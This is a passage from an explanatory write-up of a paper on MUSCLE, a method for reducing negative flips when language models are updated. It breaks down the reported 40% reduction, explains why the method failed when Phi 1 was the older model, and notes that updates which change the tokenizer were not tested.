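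The paper's headline figure, a 40% reduction in the negative flip rate, comes from the first row. Higher accuracy explains about 2.5 points of the 4.2-point drop. New errors made up 38% of all errors after the ordinary update and 30% with MUSCLE. If that share had stayed at 38%, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the negative flip rate only to 7.8%. The rest of the reduction suggests that the new model kept more of the old one's correct answers.

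MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the maths problems, so training its successor towards Phi 1's answers mostly meant copying mistakes, and the successor's accuracy fell by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change the tokenizer, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, where the two versions' probabilities no longer refer to the same tokens.
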